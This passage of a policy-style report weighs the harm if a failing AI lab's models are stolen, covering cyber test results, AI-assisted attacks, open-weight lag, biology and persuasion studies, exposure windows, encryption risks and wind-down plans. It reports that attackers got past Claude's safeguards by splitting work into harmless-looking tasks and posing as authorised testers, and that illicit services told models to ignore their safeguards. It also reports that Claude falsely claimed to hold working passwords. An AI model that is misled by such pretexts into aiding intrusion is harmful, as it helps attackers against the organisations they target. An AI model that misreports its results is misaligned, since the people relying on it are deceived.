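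A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. It also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A thief who copied the earlier version, which had the same name, would have had a model that was noticeably worse at hacking.

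No one was defending either network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the models. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that someone had already gained access to.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Its internal traffic was encrypted or signed, its computers had automated protection, and administrators had a separate workstation. Unlike in The Last Ones, the builders didn't plant a way in. The model had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give it control of the fictional company's research systems.

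On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had solved this simulation in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

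The test was easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers without first breaking into the outward-facing computers, although they still had no passwords. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits: AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, the software updates were from before September, and no security team was watching. The network was also smaller than a real company's and had no cloud services.

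AISI nevertheless calls the results a floor, because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. They are probably a floor for the models' technical ability, but not for their chance of success against a network with alert defenders. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, similarly said that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

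An outside test supports his caution. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but never succeeded against fully hardened targets. It was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but hardly any better at evading detection (it scored 52%, against 51% for Sol), which is encouraging for organisations that can afford to monitor their networks around the clock.

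### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign. It had detected the campaign that September and was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The hackers used Claude Code, a programming agent, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. To get past Claude's safeguards, they divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping a security firm carry out authorised tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that humans made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

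Several security researchers doubted this account. Anthropic didn't name the victims or publish the technical traces that other companies would need to look for the same attackers. Its first version said Claude had made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic later corrected to thousands in total, often several per second. The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret, because the attackers relied largely on existing hacking tools and much of the work may have been routine. Claude also falsely claimed to have working passwords and presented public information as secret.

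Anthropic benefits from a reputation for powerful models, but admitting that spies had used its product was also embarrassing. The campaign probably happened much as Anthropic described. Its claim about how much of the work Claude did deserves less confidence, since only Anthropic could measure that.

ARTEX is a free program that connects to a language model and directs it to break into networks. A developer published it in the summer of 2026, saying it was for authorised security testing. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using it since at least August. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, reports that the attackers included criminals and states. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints part of the notice, says some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Others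 took the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

Accounts of the largest known ARTEX attack differ. The FBI said that attackers compromised a cloud backup service, then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* says the attack enabled access to all of them. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, the security company Huntress identified at least 162 that were compromised. iAfrica also reports that a Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine. Those figures imply a success rate of under 5%, but that may be enough for attackers when software automates most of the work.

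ARTEX spread much as LLaMA did. Its developer removed the original in October, but others had already copied and modified it, and someone was selling a commercial version.

Other reports describe more disruptive attacks in less detail. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an "AI-powered hack". Neither explains what the AI did, so these attacks are of little help in estimating how much damage a stronger model would make possible.

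### What would a stolen model add for hackers?

Most ARTEX attackers seem to manage without the best models. The FBI examined attacker-controlled copies of the program and found that Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These were cheap and capable enough, and didn't noticeably refuse if the user described the work as security testing. So the attacks of 2026 didn't depend on a stolen model. A stolen model could still be useful to the same people, who may have used what they could get.

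Tests give a better idea of the difference. The figures for The Last Ones come from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Model | Weights | Attempts completed | Average progress, out of 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | Closed | 3 of 10 | 22 |
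| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open | None reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Leading US models at the time of Kimi K3's release | Closed | 6 or 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, then finished The Last Ones once. It was released 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but was much less reliable than Mythos Preview.

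The gap is wider for turning known flaws into working attacks, an especially dangerous skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. The model had to turn each flaw into an attack that ran the attacker's commands, the most serious outcome. The leading closed models succeeded on 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 succeeded on none. In July 2026, a stolen closed model could therefore have given a criminal group the ability to build finished exploits of the same general kind as EternalBlue, which no open-weight model in the comparison offered.

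Open-weight models partly make up for this by being cheaper. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised rates, one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. Repeated attempts suit a criminal looking for any poorly defended company, but are less useful against a particular well-defended target, where a weaker model may get stuck at the same point every time.

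Some sceptics question how far ahead the closed models are. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes an argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. AISI's results partly support this, since GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview but half as many as the later one. This is a good argument against treating Mythos Preview as unique, but a weaker one against worrying about theft, because GPT-5.5 is also closed and someone could steal it too.

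A stolen Astra model would add more to attackers' capabilities than a stolen Mythos Preview would, because no open-weight model is known to have solved a network like Zero Energy. Haigh expects open-weight models to gain that ability during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

### Biological and chemical weapons

No one is publicly known to have carried out a biological attack with significant help from AI. The evidence therefore comes from tests, trials and the labs' own judgements.

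An early exercise compared Meta's Llama 2 with a copy whose safeguards had been removed. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, to pose as terrorists and find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus partly because most people today have some immunity to related strains. The original model almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered copy nearly always tried to help. After one to three hours, nobody had a complete plan, though one person came very close.

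The exercise is good evidence that removing safeguards matters, but weaker evidence that the model made an attack more feasible. Participants could also search the web, and no comparison group used only the web. The model's invented facts and references wasted much of their time, a problem less common with newer models. Participants only had to collect information and never tried the laboratory work.

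Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to use the internet either with or without AI models. The participants attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus. About four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with about five without it (6.6%).

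So few people finished that little can be learned from the comparison about the effect of AI. The researchers also combined the results for individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. The trial is fairly strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists. It doesn't rule out a substantial benefit, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

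Models of the same period did far better on written tests. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI retrained it to be as good as possible at dangerous biology, to estimate what an attacker might achieve. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well. The best models in the comparison came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

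OpenAI said that releasing the model might "marginally increase" what existing open-weight models could do in biology. Zhang describes this conclusion more strongly, saying the release could add new biological capabilities. On OpenAI's evidence, a stolen closed model would have added very little in August 2025. In Hong and colleagues' trial, beginners with access to AI from the same period were no more likely to finish than those without it, so a high score on written questions is a poor guide to what a person can do at a laboratory bench.

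The labs became more worried as their models improved. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. In its June safety document (system card) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but hadn't reached Anthropic's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

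These judgements are hard to check because the labs keep the most sensitive details secret. The phrase "can't rule out" also reflects the limits of a test as much as the abilities of a model. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian parliament that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 concerns people with money and expertise. Aum Shinrikyo's experience suggests that a stolen closed model would probably help these people most, but open-weight models already supply much of the same textbook knowledge. No public study seems to compare open-weight models with the best closed models of 2026 in a real laboratory, so the size of the closed models' remaining advantage is unknown.

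Researchers have studied chemical weapons less than biological ones. The labs usually assess the two together, and no published trial seems to have tested whether AI helps people carry out the relevant chemistry.

### Persuasion

Models are already very good at persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is especially convincing because it measures what people did, not just what they said they believed. However, the participants had agreed to the conversation. A propagandist first has to get strangers' attention, and being good at arguing may not help much with that.

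A stolen closed model would probably give a propagandist little extra persuasive power. An earlier study that Hackenburg led, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it well added up to 27%. Both had a larger effect than using a bigger model, and a small open-weight model trained to persuade could match a much larger closed one. The more persuasive models also made more false claims, but that might not deter a propagandist.

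### Fraud and illicit AI services

Fraud doesn't require the best models either. In a small experiment in 2024, Heiding and colleagues sent 101 people different kinds of phishing email, which tries to trick people into clicking a harmful link. The click rate was 54% for messages that AI had researched and written for each recipient, the same as for messages by human experts, and 12% for generic phishing messages. Early that year, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with fake versions of colleagues. The criminals needed convincing video and voices, which specialised tools can produce without a leading language model.

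Bengio and colleagues find that AI-enabled scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and serious they are is limited. A stronger model might make fraud cheaper by holding long conversations with thousands of victims at once. Open-weight models can already do some of this, and fraudsters who depend on volume have good reason to choose a cheap model.

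Criminals who don't want to run a model themselves can buy access from illicit services. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found that newer services using the WormGPT name, which came from a 2023 criminal chatbot, were xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral with instructions to ignore their safeguards. Other sellers steal access. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using API keys stolen from its customers to sell access to OpenAI's image generator, along with software to bypass its filters.

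These services have mostly offered ordinary models under other names. A leaked frontier model would be a much better product, and the sellers already have customers and ways to take payment. But the seller would take a considerable risk, because the lab might recognise its model from the answers. A state that stole the weights for espionage would have even less reason to sell access, since a single careless customer could reveal the theft.

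## When and where would the harm appear?

A stolen model could cause harm within weeks, or years could pass before anyone notices any harm. WannaCry struck 28 days after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, but more than three years passed between Buckeye's first known attack with related tools and Symantec's report on it. The timing depends on the attacker's preparations, how soon likely victims defend themselves, and how soon anyone can download an equally capable model. Some countries will be ready long before others, so the same theft could do great damage in one country and none in another.

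### What delays the harm

A thief who has spent weeks or months getting a stolen closed model to run still needs a use for it. A ransomware gang already has targets, tools and a way to collect money, so it could start immediately. An engineer who copied the weights in anger might have no plan, and the file could stay on a drive until someone with a use for it bought it. People abroad bought looted Albanian rifles in much the same way once fighting began in Kosovo.

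Some plans also require things that a model can't supply, such as a laboratory and practice working in one. Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological and chemical weapons for about five years before its attack on the Tokyo subway. Stealing a model would matter less in a project that long. If open-weight models caught up after six months, the theft would put the group at most six months ahead, and only on the parts of the work where AI helps.

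States may break into networks long before they want to disrupt them. In February 2024, American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they linked to the Chinese government, had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt those networks in a crisis or war. A state could use a stolen model to gain similar access to power and water companies. It would probably do this in the first few months, when the model gave it the greatest advantage, but any damage might come years later.

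Victims may also be slow to notice an attack. Criminals who use ransomware reveal the attack to demand money, while spies try to leave no sign. A biological attack can look like a natural outbreak. In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee religious movement contaminated salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Health investigators first suspected poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and the contamination was found to be deliberate only about a year later, when the movement was breaking up. Even when victims recognise an attack, they may not know that the attacker used a stolen model.

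### How far behind are open-weight models?

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. It combined scores from many tests into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, then averaged the gaps. The average would have been six months if Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher score, rather than a statistically close one.

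Estimates for hacking are similar or a little longer. AISI's July 2026 range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on a simulated network it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar to a four-month-old closed model at hacking and to a six-month-old one overall. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind on hacking. The gap had not necessarily widened, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

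These figures probably understate what a thief would gain. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's four-month estimate, the real lag would be nearly eight months. The post's data are limited, but private and public tests showed much the same trend.

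The lag is also measured from one release to another, but a thief can steal a model before its release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it, so someone who copied it at the start would have had those weeks in addition to the lag.

A single figure also leaves out large differences between skills. Kimi K3, for example, was closer to the best closed models at attacking a simulated network than at building exploits. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reports mixed results on a set of long hacking tasks. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of them. Closed models began to do so early in 2026 and Kimi K3 followed that summer, but the best closed models were still better at continuing a long operation after setbacks.

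AISI says its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The estimate also covers only hacking, so it doesn't show how long a stolen model would give an advantage in biology. Open-weight models' lag is short only because developers, most of them Chinese, keep publishing strong models. If they stopped, a stolen model could stay dangerous for much longer.

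AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a chance for defenders to prepare with closed models before attackers can download equally good ones. But defenders also need time to get fixes to users, because attackers can learn from a fix before users install it. Firefox's code is public, so its fixes become visible before they reach users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, that required only one click from the victim.

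Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so these attacks didn't require a stolen model. The attacks also suggest that open-weight models improved quickly at building exploits after Kimi K3 failed the Chrome test in July, although the two tests aren't directly comparable. Canada's banking regulator warned the country's largest banks in July that advanced AI could leave them less time to find and fix flaws, according to The News International's *Canadian regulator warns banks of cyber threats, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). The problem is worse for organisations that change slowly. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the AI risk researcher Henry Papadatos points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't.

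### A worked example

The exposure window is the period when an attacker can use a capability that the target hasn't yet defended against. Suppose a thief copies a model on the day of its release and needs two months to set it up. An equally capable open-weight model appears four months after the release, and attackers can use it immediately.

A region that has defended itself by month 1 has no exposure window. A region that needs nine months is exposed for seven, from month 2 to month 9. Only the first two months of that exposure are due to the theft, because attackers could use the open-weight model from month 4 anyway. A region that needs three months is exposed for one month, all of it due to the theft.

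If the thief is ready at month a, the open-weight model appears at month w and the region finishes its defences at month d, then:

Total window = d − (the smaller of a and w)

Part due to the theft = (the smaller of d and w) − a

A negative result counts as zero. The table shows how the answer changes for the slow region.

| Assumption | Total window (months) | Part due to the theft (months) |
|---|---|---|
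| Original example | 7 | 2 |
| The thief needs only half a month, with help from one of the lab's engineers | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| The thief needs five months | 5 | 0 |
| The theft happens three months after the release | 5 | 0 |
| The theft happens six weeks before the release | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Attackers need a month to set up the open-weight model | 7 | 3 |
| The open-weight model appears at month 7 | 7 | 5 |
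| No open-weight model catches up within nine months | 7 | 7 |
| The region needs six months instead of nine | 4 | 2 |

How much of the harm is due to the theft depends heavily on how quickly the thief can set up the model and how long open-weight models take to match it. A thief who needs five months has a two-month advantage if open-weight models catch up in seven months, but none if they catch up in four. Help from a lab's former engineers could therefore matter a great deal, because a few weeks saved in setting up the model may be a large share of the time in which it is useful.

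In the original example, better security at the lab would cut the slow region's seven months of exposure by only two months, while defending itself three months sooner would cut it by three. But the length of exposure is a poor guide to how much harm happens during it. Between months 2 and 4, only the thief has the capability, and the thief might be a state with a particular target. After month 4, there could be thousands of attackers, most of them less skilled and looking for easy money.

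The example also treats defence as something a region finishes on a particular day. In practice, a region's largest bank might be ready within a month while its village clinics might take years. New models also keep arriving, and if a much better one appeared every four months, a region that needed nine months to respond to each would always be behind.

### Why some regions are more exposed

Old software is the most obvious reason for a long exposure window. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and many older computers can't run Windows 11. An office that can't afford new machines or extended support doesn't get the fixes, no matter how quickly Microsoft writes them. Software made for a single country's tax office or hospitals can be even harder to protect, because few people outside that country will look for its flaws.

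The damage from an attack lasts longer when too few people can respond to it. In April 2022 the Conti ransomware gang attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and then other government bodies. Tax and customs systems were down for weeks, and in May the new president declared a national emergency. Costa Rica got help from the United States, Spain and private companies. If a stolen model let criminals attack ten such countries in the same month, there might not be enough outside experts to help them all.

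Weak laboratories delay the recognition of a biological attack. The West African Ebola epidemic began in a Guinean village in December 2013, but laboratories in France didn't identify the virus until March 2014. That outbreak was natural, but a deliberate one in the same place might spread for as long before anyone recognised the disease, and the police would then start investigating about three months after the attack.

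War affects where and when the harm appears because it gives people a reason to attack, as it did in the Sahel after Libya's collapse and in Ukraine before NotPetya. A country far from the failed lab is still at risk if an enemy has the model.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warns that emerging and developing countries may be "disproportionately exposed to attackers targeting regions with weaker defenses" (Dawn, *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats*). Channel Africa reports that the IMF's reasons include limited resources, weaker regulation and dependence on foreign technology, and notes that digital finance is growing quickly in Africa. On the IMF's index of countries' readiness for AI, advanced economies average 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32 (Vota, 2026, *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready*). The index doesn't measure cyber defence,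 so it is only a rough sign of which governments could make good use of defensive AI.

This prediction is reasonable, but it isn't based on a count of attacks. Rich countries have more to steal, and the hackers who used Claude in 2025 went after large companies and government agencies. An attacker with a particular target will usually try to reach it even if its defences are stronger. Criminals who scan the internet for any weak system have more reason to pick a region that is slow to install updates, provided its victims can pay.

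Attacks can also spread from regions with weak defences to those with strong ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF paper by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), warns that many institutions share the same digital infrastructure and suppliers, and that automated attacks may move faster than people can respond. A bank in Frankfurt could install every update and still have to stop making payments because a supplier abroad had not updated its systems. The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) therefore recommends controls that stop an attack from spreading, which it describes as often costly and complex.

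### Who could use Mythos for defence?

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, meant to give defenders a head start. Computer Weekly's *Bank cyber teams on red alert as Anthropic promises them Mythos* quotes Anthropic's claim that the model had found flaws in every operating system and web browser.

The banks with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model were mainly American. CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, a Reuters story from 20 April, reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup all had access. Several senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European institution that did. Some banks without the model asked whether JPMorgan had gained an unfair advantage. Others accepted the limits, and Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, thought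 it right to restrict access for now. British banks got the model at the end of April, according to Computer Weekly.

In June Anthropic announced a much larger programme, covering 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, names 14 of the countries that joined:

- Canada, Australia and New Zealand
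- France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden
- Japan, South Korea and India

None is in Africa or Latin America, though the list may be incomplete. India is the only one that isn't rich.

Organisations elsewhere still got some benefit. Anthropic chose partners whose software matters to very many people, and it estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update is safer, wherever they live. The new partners also included SWIFT, the payments network that banks around the world use. But this approach leaves out smaller systems that only one country uses, such as a national health database.

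The American order of 12 June then interrupted access to the newer Mythos 5, and foreign organisations waited longest to get it back. The order lasted 18 days, a small part of the nine months in the worked example, but it was an awkward time to lose a defensive tool. GLM-5.2 became available to download on 16 June, and on 22 June the Five Eyes intelligence allies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

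The lasting effect may be that foreign organisations trust American models less. HSF Kramer advises companies outside the United States to plan for suddenly losing American models they depend on, and notes that multinational firms may be unable to share a tool with their own foreign staff. Legion, a legal technology company, claims in its lawsuit that its business was significantly affected when its Canadian teams lost access. A foreign hospital or power company that followed HSF Kramer's advice might avoid building its defences around the best American model, and so take longer to find flaws in its own systems.

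Joining the list was also not the same as getting the newest model. Business Standard named the EU's cybersecurity agency among the organisations that joined in June. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the agency was testing Mythos 5 by September, after negotiations between Brussels and Anthropic. The agency may already have had the earlier Mythos Preview. If it didn't, it waited five months from the April announcement, longer than the shortest estimates of the open-weight lag.

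The IMF expects the protection from restricted access to erode quickly as more developers train powerful models and some of those models leak, according to a passage quoted in Security World Market's *IMF warns AI fuels security risks in financial sector*. Defenders without access to Mythos can use open-weight models instead. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, The Next Web reports. However, open-weight models are weaker, and large ones need expensive servers. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* describes access to computing power as wildly unequal between countries, so the regions that most need free defensive models may be the least able to run them.

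### Encrypted data collected years earlier

The longest delays may involve data that someone has already stolen but can't yet read. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the operators of sensitive American military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption. AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in present-day encryption, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal story. An official wouldn't name the companies but said the warning concerned a different discovery from the highly theoretical one Anthropic had published two days earlier.

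It is unclear how serious the weaknesses are. The NSA and two other American cybersecurity authorities played down the immediate risk. Joseph Hall, who works for an encryption company, thought the government wasn't claiming that anyone had broken today's encryption, but the software developer Filippo Valsorda found the NSA's statement unusual. In a joint statement, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies supported the push for stronger protection and promised to help organisations and governments upgrade, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

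Old data is at risk because of how two computers set up a private connection. They first use a public-key method, such as RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, to agree on a secret key, then encrypt everything they send with that key. Someone who records the whole exchange can't read it at the time, but if they later learn to break the public-key method, they can work out the secret key and read the recording. Intelligence agencies call this "harvest now, decrypt later". NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023) warned that attackers could be doing this in preparation for quantum computers, which should eventually be able to break these methods. The NSA's December 2026 warning says that adversaries are already collecting such data.

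The replacement methods are called post-quantum cryptography because they are meant to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. An American executive order of 22 June 2026 requires the most important government systems to use them for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031, according to *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto*. Two days later, Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, told federal agencies to carry out the order. Upgrading protects new messages but not those that someone has already recorded.

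The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years an organisation needs to upgrade its encryption, and z the years until an attacker can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some of the data will become readable too soon. Suppose diplomatic messages must stay secret for 25 years, the upgrade takes four, and attackers can break the old encryption after eight. An attacker who recorded a message today could read it for the last 17 of its 25 years, and could read one sent just before the upgrade for the last 21.

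A failing lab could shorten z. If someone stole a code-breaking method the lab had discovered and was able to use it in year 3, today's message would be readable for 22 years instead of 17. Messages sent in the fourth year, before the upgrade finished, would be readable as soon as the attacker intercepted them. CBS News notes that any such methods may be vulnerable to theft because hackers have broken into AI companies. A mathematical method might fit in a few pages, so the limits on outgoing traffic that slow the theft of a model would not protect it. An employee could leave with the method memorized, or a bankrupt lab could sell internal records that contain it. The thief wouldn't need the model, but carrying out the method might still take more computing power than most attackers have.

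The amount of new data at risk depends on how quickly each country upgrades its encryption. Head Topics' *NSA Warning*, a second-hand news summary, cites a British official who said 70% of Britain's internet traffic was already protected from the new discoveries. People with recent phones and browsers will mostly get better encryption through ordinary updates. Large organisations with custom-built systems have much more work to do. The American deadlines don't bind foreign governments.

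Decrypting data that someone has already recorded would harm the people described in it, wherever they live by then. They might never learn the cause, because the attacker would decrypt the data on its own computers and leave no trace on theirs. A government could arrest an informant in 2034 because of a message sent in 2026, long after the lab that discovered the decryption method had closed.

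## What could keep a model secure when its institution fails?

A lab's models are more likely to stay secure if the lab collapses when it has decided in advance who will guard them and how to pay for it. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires large American banks to plan for their own failure by writing "living wills". *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a proposal by the think tank New Consensus for dealing with failed banks and AI companies, describes these as plans for a bank's orderly liquidation. A bank has to identify the services that must continue while it closes, and the staff, computer systems and cash they depend on. It files the plan with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. The two agencies can reject a plan that isn't credible, and in April 2016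 they rejected five, including JPMorgan Chase's.

No leading lab seems to have published a wind-down plan like a bank's. A lab's plan could be much shorter, because its main purpose would be to keep track of a small number of files until someone else could guard or delete them.

### What a wind-down plan would contain

The plan would start with an inventory of every copy of every model, including backups, unreleased versions and copies on other companies' machines. For each copy, it would record its location, who has access to it and the encryption key that protects it. This list would be very useful to a thief, so the lab would have to guard it closely. Banks have a similar problem with their living wills, and publish only a summary of them.

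The inventory also lets the lab revoke access in a sensible order. Former staff and contractors should lose it immediately, but the engineers who will move or delete the weights need theirs until they finish. If the system requires two people to approve each step, the plan should name substitutes in case the usual approvers have resigned.

The lab also has to set aside money for security where its creditors can't take it, for instance in a trust. It should do this while it is financially healthy, because a court might reverse a payment that an insolvent company made to keep money from its creditors.

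Much of the money would go to key staff. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the FDIC offered the bank's employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their normal pay. A lab could promise its security engineers the same, with part of the money due only after they hand over the weights. The lab has to make this promise before it fails, because its engineers could find new jobs in a week, and the grants for Soviet weapons scientists took about two years to arrive.

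A named successor would agree in advance to take custody of the models and would practise the handover. American courts generally won't enforce a clause that takes property from a company just because it has become insolvent, so the contract might instead start the handover when the lab no longer has enough security staff to cover every shift.

The plan also needs rules on which copies to delete and which to seal. Deletion is the safest protection against theft, but it destroys something creditors could sell and may destroy evidence. If a lab failed because its model had helped cause a disaster, investigators and victims' lawyers would want to examine that model. New Consensus would let a federal agency forbid a failing AI company from deleting its weights, partly to stop managers from hiding safety violations.

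Sealing a model is a compromise in which staff encrypt one copy, store it offline and divide the key among several organisations. They could use a method called secret sharing to split the key into five parts, so that any three would unlock the file but two would reveal nothing. Suppose each organisation has a 10% chance of letting a thief take its part and a 10% chance of losing it. If these events are independent, there is about a 0.9% chance that a thief gets at least three parts, and the same chance that too few parts remain to open the file. If a single organisation held the whole key, each risk would be 10%. The advantage of splitting the key would be smaller in a civil war, which could affect all five organisations at once.

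Finally, the plan should specify which authorities the lab will notify, and when. At least one employee on each shift should know whom to call, and someone at the lab should have clearance to receive classified warnings from those authorities.

### The last 30 days of an invented lab

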